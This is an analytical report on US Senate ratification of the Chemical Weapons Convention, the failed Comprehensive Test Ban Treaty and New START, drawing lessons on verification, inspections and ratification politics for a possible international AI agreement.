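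President Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993. Approval looked easy because Ronald Reagan's officials had drafted most of the inspection rules, George Bush's administration had signed the text, and Congress had already ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985. The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in 1994, but the White House did not press for a vote while Democrats controlled the Senate. Republicans won the majority that November, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who opposed the convention, became the committee's chairman.

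Supporters needed a year and a half to get the convention past Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) is the fullest account, written by Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, who took part in the campaign for approval and are hard on its opponents. In December 1995 Senator John Kerry used negotiations over a State Department bill to win a promise that the committee would release the convention by the end of April 1996. Richard Lugar, a Republican, then won a committee majority for a resolution more favourable to the convention than Helms's. In June the Senate unanimously agreed to vote by 14 September.

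That put the vote in the middle of a presidential campaign. On 11 September the Republican candidate, Bob Dole, wrote to the majority leader, Trent Lott, warning against "illusory" arms control. The next day the administration, which had done little lobbying, asked Lott to withdraw the convention.

Claiborne Pell, who had chaired the committee in 1994, gave the reasons for deferring action in the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996). Opponents were expected to offer two amendments. One would have stopped Clinton from ratifying until the head of the CIA certified "high confidence" in detecting violations. Pell said no director could do so, because people can make chemical weapons in small spaces with simple equipment. The other would have made Clinton wait until Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria joined. Either could have passed by a simple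 majority and kept the United States out of the convention.

### A deadline the Senate could not move

On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the convention. This meant it would enter into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States had ratified it.

The United States would have lost influence by staying out. It would have had no vote on 6 May, when members were due to meet in The Hague to choose the Executive Council and the OPCW's first director-general. American companies would also have lost trade, because members had to restrict chemical sales to and from non-members. American negotiators had insisted on these restrictions to put pressure on hostile states. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, estimated that the restrictions could put $600 million a year in American sales at risk, according to the White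 House's *Industry strongly supports CWC*.

The deadline gave senators who disliked the convention a reason to let it through, but it also strengthened their bargaining position. Krepon and colleagues point out that as April approached, arguments for further delay grew weaker and the White House grew more willing to make concessions.

### Helms's price

The convention went back to the committee when a new Congress met in January 1997. Helms wrote to Lott that other business came first, including a reorganisation of the State Department, reform of the United Nations and a national missile defence. Lott appointed nine Republicans to negotiate with the White House and left Lugar out. The administration offered twelve conditions at the first meeting, and after some thirty hours of talks the two sides were working on about thirty conditions. Helms said in March that the convention would stay in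 his committee unless he got the changes he wanted, and Democrats threatened to hold up other Senate business in return.

The deal came on 17 April, when senators agreed unanimously to take the convention out of the committee and vote a week later. At the same time, Clinton agreed to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US Information Agency and parts of the foreign aid agency into the State Department. He had vetoed a milder version of this plan a year earlier. He also agreed to ask the Senate to approve changes to two existing arms treaties, and to let Helms's committee approve any plan for paying the country's debts to the United Nations. Clinton denied that he had agreed to these things in exchange for the vote. His national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told reporters that if he were in their place, "I wouldn't believe it".

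Helms got most of what he had asked for and still voted against the convention. He lost the vote, but he had shown how many concessions a chairman could get in exchange for allowing one, and he used the same post against the nuclear test ban two years later.

### Twenty-eight conditions, and five that failed

Helms's own resolution of ratification came to the floor with 33 conditions. Under the deal, 28 were already settled. Senators could remove any of the other five by majority vote, and Biden moved to strike each one, as Leklem (1997) reports in *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*. Two delayed American membership until other countries acted, Russia in one case and a list including China, Iran and North Korea in the other. A third required high confidence that the CIA could detect violations involving as little as one ton of agent. A fourth required changes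 to the convention's articles on chemical trade and defensive aid. The last barred any inspector who came from certain countries.

All five of Biden's motions succeeded, though the one on inspectors passed by only 56 to 44. Vice President Al Gore had gone to the Capitol in case he had to break a tie. Some senators who later supported the convention had voted to keep the condition on inspectors, which could have caused a diplomatic dispute. Lott was one of them, and he also voted to keep the other four conditions.

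Dole had changed sides the day before, saying that the agreed conditions had improved the convention. Lott announced his support during the debate, after Clinton promised in a letter that he would be prepared to withdraw if other countries abused the articles on trade and aid in ways that endangered the United States. The resolution passed 74 to 26, seven votes more than it needed, with Republicans split 29 to 26 in favor. Clinton ratified the convention the next day, which made the United States one of 87 original parties.

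The convention prohibits reservations, so the Senate instead attached conditions that bound the president. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* lists all 28. Many require reports to Congress. Others cap the American contribution to the OPCW at $25 million a year, or require the president to certify annually that the convention is not significantly harming legitimate chemical and pharmaceutical businesses. In Condition 25, the most important for later agreements, the Senate declares that it intends to approve militarily significant arms limits only as treaties, although the statute under which Congress approved SALT I also allows approval by ordinary law.

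Condition 18, which prohibits sending samples taken in the United States to a foreign laboratory, worried the convention's supporters most. Senate and White House staff rejected suggestions to reword it or put it to a separate vote. Krepon and colleagues trace it more to a concession that White House staff offered in advance than to any Republican demand. White House staff apparently believed that inspectors could settle doubtful results in an American mobile laboratory.

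### Why the chemical industry wanted to be inspected

Fifty-three chemical executives, from companies including Dow, DuPont and Exxon Chemical, signed a letter in August 1996 urging senators to approve the convention. They said the industry had worked on it for more than 15 years and helped write its protections for confidential information. Companies had tested the reporting forms and hosted trial inspections. Fred Webber, president of the manufacturers' association, told Helms's committee that the industry had begun with many of the same worries as the critics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*.

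The chemical industry also had money at stake. It exported $60 billion of goods a year, and its executives warned that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales if the United States stayed out of the convention. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry was motivated by the prospect of selling more chemicals to countries such as Iran.

Helms answered that the association spoke for only 191 companies, while the convention would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. The administration put the number at about 2,000. Helms also quoted the former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who had testified that large firms cope well with regulation and benefit when smaller rivals cannot. The argument was reasonable, but small firms gave it little support. An association of 260 mostly small chemical makers backed the convention, and the main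 small-business federation denied opposing it.

### Bound by the convention, without a law to carry it out

From 29 April 1997, international law required the United States to declare its chemical plants and open them to inspectors, but US officials could not yet make companies cooperate. The Senate had promised to take up the implementing bill by the end of May, and both houses passed versions of it. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the House added an unrelated provision shortly before a recess, the Senate did not vote on it, and the bill died. Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* as part of a large spending law on 21 October 1998.

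Regulations took another year, partly because agencies argued over which of them should take the lead. The United States submitted its industry declaration in May 2000, three years late and more than seven years after signing. Until then inspectors could not make routine visits to American chemical companies, so European plants received most of the inspections. In 1999 European governments refused to accept more inspections until the United States complied.

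### Warrants, refusals and samples

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. Helms had warned that foreign inspectors would have greater powers than American police. Under the Act, officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which may be refused for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the government must get a warrant from a judge, and the kind of warrant depends on the type of inspection.

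For a routine visit, officials need an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if they show that the site is subject to routine inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the convention's procedures. They need no evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which is much harder to get because it requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government might have real suspicions but too little evidence, or evidence from spies that it would not show to an American judge. The United States could then struggle to provide access it had promised.

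Congress added other protections:

- An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, and staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not.
- Inspectors may not see financial, pricing or research data unless the convention requires it.
- A company can sue the United States if an inspector leaks its trade secrets. Once it has presented a plausible case, the government must disprove it.
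- The government may not make companies waive their constitutional rights in order to win contracts or benefits.

Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day and up to a year in prison.

Critics objected most to section 307, which lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. Congress added this power in the implementing law, although the Senate's 28 conditions had not included it and the convention obliges members to accept challenge inspections. Tucker calls the power the most damaging of three American exemptions. The others are the ban on sending samples abroad, which the Act repeats, and a limit on how many plants must report or accept routine visits. Biden had told the committee in 1997 that the proposed international rule would exempt mixtures containing less than 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical,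 but Congress set the figure at 80 percent.

By 2001, Tucker writes, India and Russia had taken steps to copy some of these exemptions. No member had yet requested a challenge inspection, and he feared that the United States would be in a weak position to object if a country such as Iran refused one. It is hard to say how much of this the Act caused, because other governments had their own reasons to limit inspections and the OPCW was short of money. Tucker also found that inspected American companies were generally willing to compromise, while government officials refused to.

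### What carries over to AI companies

An AI agreement would raise almost the same legal problems. AI companies have the same Fourth Amendment rights as chemical companies. Routine checks of declared sites chosen by a neutral procedure should be fairly easy to authorise. Surprise inspections based on another government's suspicions would have difficulty meeting the probable-cause test. Drafters could reduce this difficulty by relying mainly on routine checks, as long as secret sites were hard to build.

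A related case raised the question of whether a treaty can extend the powers of Congress. Prosecutors had charged a woman under the 1998 Act for an ordinary local poisoning. In 2014 the Supreme Court avoided the question by ruling that the Act did not cover her conduct. This problem would be smaller for rules on companies that sell AI across the country, because Congress can already regulate interstate commerce.

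AI companies are much less likely to support an agreement than chemical companies were. Chemical companies did not make their money from nerve gas, and the convention left nearly all their products alone. A limit on AI training would restrict the product that leading AI companies compete to improve. They might still prefer a common limit to an unrestrained race, but they would have far more to lose. The objection about small firms would be weaker, however, because very few companies can afford the largest training runs.

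The exemptions would also have different effects in an AI agreement. Inspectors can learn what they need from a chemical sample without taking away anything of great value. A copy of an AI model could be worth billions of dollars and useful to a foreign army, so Congress would almost certainly forbid inspectors to take one abroad, and they would have to do their checks on site. A power to refuse inspections on security grounds would be more dangerous than it was for chemicals. If the most important data centres served both commercial customers and the armed forces, a president could plausibly exempt them, and China could claim the same right.

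The deadline may be the hardest feature to reproduce. It worked because 65 other countries could bring the convention into force without the United States and penalise American exporters for staying out. An agreement between the United States and China alone could not enter into force until both had ratified it, so the Senate could delay it without the United States being excluded. A wider agreement could take effect after a set number of countries had ratified it, and restrict trade in AI chips or services with non-members. But if it took effect without the United States, it would not cover many of the companies it was meant to limit.

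## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty: rejection in 1999 and its consequences

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, twelve days after agreeing to hold a vote. According to Congressional Research Service findings reported by FAS, the United States signed about 20 arms control agreements in the 60 years to 2015, and the Senate voted down only this one. The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 countries, including the United States, must all ratify it first.

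### Two years without a hearing

Ratifying the treaty would have changed little in American practice, since the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The treaty would have made that moratorium binding and permanent. It would also have given members a network of 321 monitoring stations and the right to request an inspection where they suspected a test.

Jesse Helms, who still chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told Clinton in January 1998 that he would hold no hearings until the administration sent him the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the 1997 changes to the ABM Treaty. Officials were waiting to submit the ABM changes until Russia's parliament ratified START II, a treaty on long-range weapons, but it did not do so in time. In the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Daryl Kimball, who led a coalition of groups campaigning for the test ban, blames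 much of the delay on the White House. It appointed nobody to coordinate support for the treaty, and in the first half of 1999 Clinton's impeachment trial and the war with Yugoslavia took up most of its attention.

In July 1999 all 45 Senate Democrats signed a letter asking for hearings on the treaty. They wanted the Senate to act before a conference in Vienna in October, where countries that had ratified would discuss how to bring the treaty into force. Polls showed that at least 70 percent of Americans favoured a ban, and Democrats expected this to pressure Republicans. When Helms refused to hold them, Senator Byron Dorgan threatened to hold up other Senate business until the treaty reached the floor.

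Dorgan did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had been counting votes since the spring. Kyl and James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, were lobbying undecided Republicans. By Kyl's account they had 34 votes against the treaty by 14 September, enough to defeat it. By the end of the month they had 42.

### The agreement to vote

In late September Joseph Biden and other Democrats planned a non-binding resolution that called for a vote on the treaty by the end of March 2000. At a meeting with White House officials, they discussed whether Trent Lott, the majority leader, might respond by scheduling a vote at short notice, and thought it unlikely. On 29 September Lott offered them a vote within about a week, with ten hours of debate beforehand. Democrats bargained for a few more days and more debating time, and accepted on 1 October.

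The treaty's supporters had been demanding a vote for months and would have looked foolish refusing one. Refusing would probably also have delayed the treaty until mid-2001 or later because of the 2000 election. Some supporters wanted to put Republicans on record before that election, and Biden asked whether they would rather die "with no one knowing who shot you". Supporters also still believed many Republicans were undecided.

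The agreement took the treaty out of Helms's committee, a step that Democrats had requested, according to Lott in the Congressional Record. But it also limited each party's leader to one amendment. In 1997, months of bargaining had produced 28 conditions that reassured senators about the Chemical Weapons Convention. This time Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, used his one amendment for six safeguards that Clinton had adopted in 1995. In them, Clinton promised well-funded laboratories and readiness to resume testing, as Kennedy had in 1963. The sixth safeguard added that the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a crucial type of weapon as safe and reliable.

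The Senate arranges most of its business by unanimous consent. One senator can block such an agreement, but once the Senate has made it, changing it takes the consent of all 100. No supporter of the treaty objected on 1 October. After that, any one senator in Kyl's group could keep the vote on schedule by refusing to change the agreement. An early vote helps opponents who already have the 34 votes needed to defeat a treaty, whereas opponents of SALT II and the Chemical Weapons Convention had benefited from delay.

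### Why 62 senators could not stop the vote

Within days, senators from both parties told Clinton he would lose. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, Daschle and Lott began discussing a postponement as early as 5 October. Lott wanted Clinton to request the delay and to promise not to revive the treaty during his presidency. Clinton made the request in writing on 11 October but would not make the promise. The next day Daschle offered his own pledge not to bring up the treaty before 2001, barring "extraordinary circumstances" such as new tests in South Asia, and Lott tentatively agreed.

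Kyl, Helms and three other senators then told Lott they would block any new agreement. One of them, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, said on the Senate floor that a postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that".

On the same day, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay until the next Congress. The letter had no procedural force, because changing the agreement still required the consent of all 100 senators. But senators could still have stopped the vote on 13 October, when Lott had to move that the Senate return to the treaty. Fifty votes against the motion would have defeated it, so the 45 Democrats needed five of the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter.

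Lott had not given Republicans permission to oppose his motion, so the vote became a test of party loyalty. The motion passed by 55 to 45, and every Republican voted for it, including the four who supported the treaty. Before the vote, Robert Byrd, a Democrat and former majority leader, asked for 15 minutes to speak, and Lott objected (Congressional Record, 1999). Byrd later answered "present" instead of voting on the treaty, which fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

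### Keeping weapons reliable without testing

Opponents argued that the United States would gradually lose confidence in weapons that it could not test. Six former defense secretaries made this case in a letter to the Senate, and Kyl (2000) later gave more detail in *Senator Kyl Speech Opposing CTBT*. About a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems after deployment, and in three quarters of those cases only testing had revealed the problem. The weapons were expected to last about 20 years. In the past the United States had replaced old designs with new ones, which it could not do under a ban. Kyl also doubted that it could build exact copies of the old weapons, because scientists at Los Alamos were producing purer plutonium than before and did not know whether the old impurities had helped the weapons work.

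Kimball answered with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories. They had found about 830 defects between 1958 and 1993, less than 1 percent of them in nuclear tests. Engineers had found the rest mainly by taking weapons apart and inspecting them. Both sets of figures can be right, because Kyl counted designs and Kimball counted individual defects. A single fault revealed by a test could put an entire design on Kyl's list. The physicist Richard Garwin told Helms's committee that components rebuilt to their original specifications would be as good as new.

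The directors of the three laboratories ran much of the $4.5 billion-a-year "stockpile stewardship" programme, which uses computer simulations and experiments in place of nuclear tests. On 7 October they told senators that they could not guarantee the programme's success, which hurt the treaty's chances. The next day they wrote that they were confident it would work if Congress fully supported it, but opponents were already citing their testimony.

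The evidence since 1999 favours the treaty's supporters, because the United States has kept its arsenal for 34 years without a test. Donald Trump's first administration declined to seek ratification but promised not to resume testing unless the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal required it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. When Trump announced new tests in October 2025, he cited other countries' testing, not a fault in American weapons. The evidence does not fully settle the matter, since the former secretaries had predicted that confidence would decline over decades, and officials must still rely on the laboratories' judgment.

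### Tests too small to detect

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, and Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, testified that nobody could verify the ban on the smallest ones. Kyl said a country could cheat by muffling a test in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, or by testing anonymously in the open ocean. The treaty also lets a country keep inspectors out of up to 50 square kilometres. Kyl feared that the United States would obey the ban while others carried out useful small tests.

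Supporters admitted that some tests might escape detection, but Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that such tests were not militarily significant. Kimball added that a country could not properly assess a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, the main type in modern arsenals, with an explosion below a few hundred tons. To deter cheating, monitors only had to make the risk of getting caught outweigh the benefit.

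A dispute in 2026 tested these arguments. In February Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring network, said its stations had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, and the organisation could not determine their cause. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive at the Chinese test site either.

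Some seismologists can detect smaller explosions at known test sites, where they have records of earlier explosions for comparison. One estimate from 2020 put the detection limit there at a few tons. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, also cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report that found decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. Tests below 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its weapons and develop simple low-yield ones. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help it improve its designs.

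Opponents were right that the monitoring network could miss tests of some value, and supporters dismissed this concern too quickly. But the Senate's vote also left the United States with fewer ways to investigate suspected tests. The treaty provides for short-notice on-site inspections, which might have settled what happened in 2020, but members cannot use them until it enters into force.

### Partisanship, poor planning or honest doubts

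Clinton blamed the defeat on partisan politics, while Lott said the treaty had failed on its merits. The Los Angeles Times' *Impeachment Drama Act III* argued that the distrust left by Clinton's impeachment hurt the treaty as much as its technical shortcomings did. In the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, John Isaacs, who had worked around Congress for 27 years, thought Lott had handled the treaty like a domestic dispute over gun control or the minimum wage. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* faulted the White House for two years of weak lobbying.

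The two parties also disagreed about whether the Senate had examined the treaty properly. The White House pointed out that the ABM Treaty had received eight days of committee hearings and 18 days on the floor. Kyl replied that three committees had heard more than 30 witnesses on the test ban. He added that nearly all Democrats had backed it from the start, so they had not needed more time to decide.

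Partisanship best explains the procedural vote on 13 October, when 24 Republicans who wanted a delay helped Lott to prevent one. Poor planning explains why Democrats accepted a vote that they already lacked the support to win. But more time probably would not have produced 67 votes. Even if every Democrat had voted for the treaty, supporters would have needed 22 Republicans, almost as many as signed the letter. The signatories included John Warner, Pete Domenici and Richard Lugar, who had declared their opposition to the treaty by the end of the first day of debate.

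Lugar's vote is particularly hard to attribute to partisanship. He had worked against Helms to win approval for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and he complained that the Senate was rushing the test ban. He still thought the treaty was not "of the same caliber" as earlier ones. NTI later credited the opponents with a detailed and well-researched case. Doubts about verification and reliability were probably enough to deny the treaty two thirds of the Senate. Without the partisan hostility and poor planning, it would more likely have stayed in committee than been publicly defeated.

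Doubts about verification are the most likely of these causes to recur with an AI agreement. Senators would ask whether China could hide a training run or split it among several sites, and how much it could gain from runs too small to detect. The answer to the last question would keep changing, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computing power. The argument about reliability could also return, as a fear that the United States could not develop the AI it needed to defend itself. A fixed-term agreement would require less certainty about the future than the test ban, which was permanent.

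Supporters of an AI agreement could avoid the planning mistakes of 1999 by counting their likely votes before demanding a Senate vote. Partisan hostility would depend on who held office. From January 2027 a Republican president would be sending agreements to a Senate with a Democratic majority, so the resistance might come from Democrats this time.

### One of 44 countries

The test ban enters into force 180 days after all 44 countries on a list have ratified it. These are the countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. No country on the list therefore has to accept the ban while a potential nuclear rival remains free of it. Each of the 44 can also veto the treaty's entry into force for all the others, and in the United States 34 senators can exercise that veto.

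The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any countries, to take effect. The test ban had 93 by July 2002, so under the same rule it would have been in force for more than two decades. By September 2026 it had 179. Tonga ratified the treaty that year, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, but this brought it no closer to taking effect because Tonga is not on the list of countries that must ratify.

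Thirty-five of the 44 states have ratified the treaty. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the other nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it.

The treaty offers only a weak remedy for delays in ratification. Three years after it opened for signature, the countries that had ratified could begin meeting to discuss ways to speed up ratification by the others, as NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. They decide by consensus and have no power to make a reluctant country ratify. Their first conference, in Vienna, ended five days before the Senate's vote with an appeal to the remaining countries to ratify.

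The Senate's vote made it easier for other countries to wait. An Indian analyst quoted by Cirincione (1999) said that "India can just relax now". Boris Yeltsin still sent the treaty to Russia's parliament in November 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, China Continue to Support CTBT* (1999), and Russia ratified it the following year. In 2023 Russia revoked its ratification but remained a signatory, which put it in the same position as the United States. The number of ratifications still needed for the treaty to enter into force rose from eight to nine.

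An AI agreement could enter into force once the United States, China, and a set number of any other countries have ratified it. Each additional country named as a required party would add another legislature that could block the agreement.

### Testing and ratification since the defeat

No president has brought the treaty back to a vote, although it remains before the Senate. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010, and he focused on New START, an arms reduction treaty with Russia. Joe Biden supported the test ban as president but did not press for a vote.

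The moratorium has lasted without ratification, and North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion this century, most recently in 2017. On 30 October 2025, however, Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department maintains the weapons, quickly denied any plan to resume nuclear testing, and the United States had not resumed it by late September 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball, now the association's director, said the administration had taken no active steps towards a test in 2026, but he believed it was still exploring its options.

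The monitoring network also operates although the treaty is not in force. The CTBTO had 307 of its 337 planned facilities running in February 2026. Governments can build and pay for much of an agreement's verification system before the last legislature approves it, but they cannot use the agreement's inspection rights until it enters into force.

The United States, Russia and China could still agree to voluntary checks. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who headed the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, suggested that the three countries use radiation detectors to observe each other's subcritical experiments, which do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. On 19 November 2026 their leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They could use this dialogue to arrange such visits as a political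 commitment.

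## New START, 2010–2026: approval at a price

Eleven years after rejecting the test ban, the Senate approved New START, a US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26. It replaced the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I), whose inspections had ended more than a year before the new treaty took effect. To win approval, President Barack Obama promised more money for nuclear weapons and accepted 14 binding conditions. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the two countries have not agreed on any binding limits since.

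The treaty made fairly modest changes. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads, down from the 1,700 to 2,200 allowed by the Moscow Treaty of 2002, on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told senators that Russia was already below the new limit on missiles and bombers, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). The treaty also allowed 18 inspections a year and let both sides modernise their weapons.

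| Date | Step | Time since signing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2009 | START I expires | |
| 8 April 2010 | Obama and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev sign New START | |
| 13 May 2010 | Obama sends it to the Senate | 5 weeks |
| 16 September 2010 | The Foreign Relations Committee approves it, 14–4 | 23 weeks |
| 22 December 2010 | The Senate approves it, 71–26 | 37 weeks |
| Late January 2011 | Both houses of Russia's parliament approve it | 42 weeks |
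| 5 February 2011 | It enters into force | 43 weeks |

### Fourteen months without inspections

Senators had foreseen the gap in inspections. The Moscow Treaty had none of its own and relied on those of START I, which was due to expire in 2009. When senators asked about this in 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld replied that there was "plenty of time". Talks on a replacement began in 2006, but Russia wanted a binding agreement and George W. Bush's administration preferred voluntary data exchanges and visits. Negotiators started work on New START only in 2009.

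The two governments could have extended START I for five years while they negotiated, as the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* points out. Instead, The Washington Times (2009) reported, negotiators spent weeks on a binding "bridging mechanism" to keep some verification going and missed the deadline. Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working "in the spirit" of the old treaty. This political commitment gave inspectors no right to enter a base.

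For 15 years, American inspectors visited Russian bases every few weeks to look into silos, count warheads and measure missiles. The visits stopped when START I expired. A State Department office had received Russia's messages about routine movements of missiles and bombers around the clock, but these dwindled, according to Federal News Network's *START expiration ends U.S. inspection of Russian nuclear bases* (2010). The United States still had its satellites, but General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that without a treaty planners would have to guess at Russia's forces and might build too few weapons or too many.

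Supporters used the gap as a reason to approve the treaty quickly. Mike Enzi, a Republican from Wyoming, disagreed because both governments had already promised not to act against the spirit of the treaty. That political commitment made the gap less risky, which weakened the case for closing it.

The United States could tolerate the gap because it had learned a great deal from earlier inspections and because missile forces change slowly. Inspectors' knowledge of an AI company would go out of date much faster. In fourteen months, a company could train several new models and fill a data centre with new chips.

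### How supporters found 71 votes

Democrats and their two independent allies held 58 Senate seats, so they needed nine Republican votes if every senator voted. In December 2009, before negotiators had finished the text, 41 senators, including every Republican, wrote to Obama setting out what they required on the treaty and on nuclear modernisation, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2010). The signatories had more than enough votes to defeat the treaty, so Obama had to take the letter seriously.

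Officials began briefing senators in June 2009, during the negotiations. After the signing, the Foreign Relations Committee held 12 hearings, and the Senate as a whole held more than 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). The witnesses included Henry Kissinger, James Baker, Brent Scowcroft and Stephen Hadley, who had all held senior posts under Republican presidents.

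Senators also sent officials written questions, and the answers had legal weight. Since 1988 the Senate has required presidents to interpret arms treaties according to the understanding they shared with the Senate when it consented, including what officials told senators about the text. Some answers became conditions. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote that the treaty did not require the United States to give Russia data from tests of missile interceptors, and the committee then required Obama to certify this before the treaty could take effect.

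Missile defence was the most sensitive subject. The treaty's preamble recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had said it might withdraw if American defences threatened its nuclear forces. One article banned converting missile silos to hold interceptors. Military officials had no plans to do this, but John McCain, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, thought even an unimportant limit set a bad precedent.

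Changing the text would have meant going back to Russia, so the Foreign Relations Committee voted 13–6 against deleting the disputed words from the preamble. The Senate instead addressed the objection in its resolution of ratification, which recorded an understanding that the treaty put no other limits on missile defence. The resolution also required Obama to certify, and tell Russia, that the United States would keep improving its missile defences. McCain still voted against the treaty.

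Three Republicans supported the treaty in committee, including Richard Lugar, who wrote the version of the resolution the committee adopted. The full Senate did not vote before the November elections, in which Republicans gained seats. Jon Kyl, who had organised the test ban's defeat and was now the Senate Republicans' deputy leader, was still negotiating over money. The Arms Control Association's *Sen. Kyl Attempts to Kill New START with More Quibbles* called his letter of 24 November a last attempt to delay the vote.

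Delay would probably have made approval harder. The treaty would have gone back to the committee in January, when Democrats and their allies would have held 53 seats instead of 58. Thirteen Republicans voted for it in December, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), but three of them were about to leave the Senate. That would have left 63 supporters, four short of two-thirds if all 100 senators voted. Enzi complained that senators outside the committee had not had time to get their questions answered.

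### The money, and what Congress delivered

Congress had linked the treaty to modernisation before anyone signed it. Section 1251 of a 2009 defence law required Obama to send Congress a ten-year plan for the nuclear arsenal soon after he submitted the treaty. The plan he sent in May 2010 included $80 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads. McCain objected that about $70 billion of this would only keep the agency's work at its existing level.

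Kyl pressed for more. The Obama administration's *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* offered $41.6 billion for the five years from 2012, $4.1 billion more than the earlier plan, bringing the ten-year total to more than $85 billion. The directors of the three weapons laboratories wrote on 1 December that the new plan gave them "adequate support", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Budget More Than Enough to Maintain Arsenal and Modernize Complex*.

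On 20 December, two days before the vote, Obama repeated the figure in a letter to Lamar Alexander, printed in the Congressional Record (2010). Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee, and three other senators had written to Obama about the money, and all four voted for the treaty. Kyl, who had negotiated the concessions, voted against it. In 1997, Jesse Helms had likewise voted against the Chemical Weapons Convention after negotiating concessions on it. In both cases, the concessions won over other Republicans.

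Approval cost less than $85 billion, since most of that money would have gone to the agency anyway. The May plan added about $9 billion, after inflation, to existing spending, and the November update added roughly $5 billion more. Obama's own officials also wanted some of the increase. Linton Brooks, who had run the agency under Bush, said "I'd have killed for that budget", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

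Congress soon provided less than Obama had promised to request. Reif (2013), in *Fact Sheet*, reports that six days after the treaty took effect, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting $312 million from the 2011 request for weapons work. House Republicans sought to cut almost $600 million the next year. Congress restored part of the money both times, but a 2011 law to reduce the deficit then put more pressure on defence spending.

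The administration also changed its plans. The Senate had required Obama to certify that he intended to speed up the design of a plutonium facility at Los Alamos and then request full funding for it. He certified this on 2 February 2011, but a year later his administration postponed the facility by at least five years. Costs had risen sharply on other projects, and officials thought existing buildings would do for now. Obama's 2014 budget requested about $7.9 billion for weapons work, compared with $8.4 billion in the November plan.

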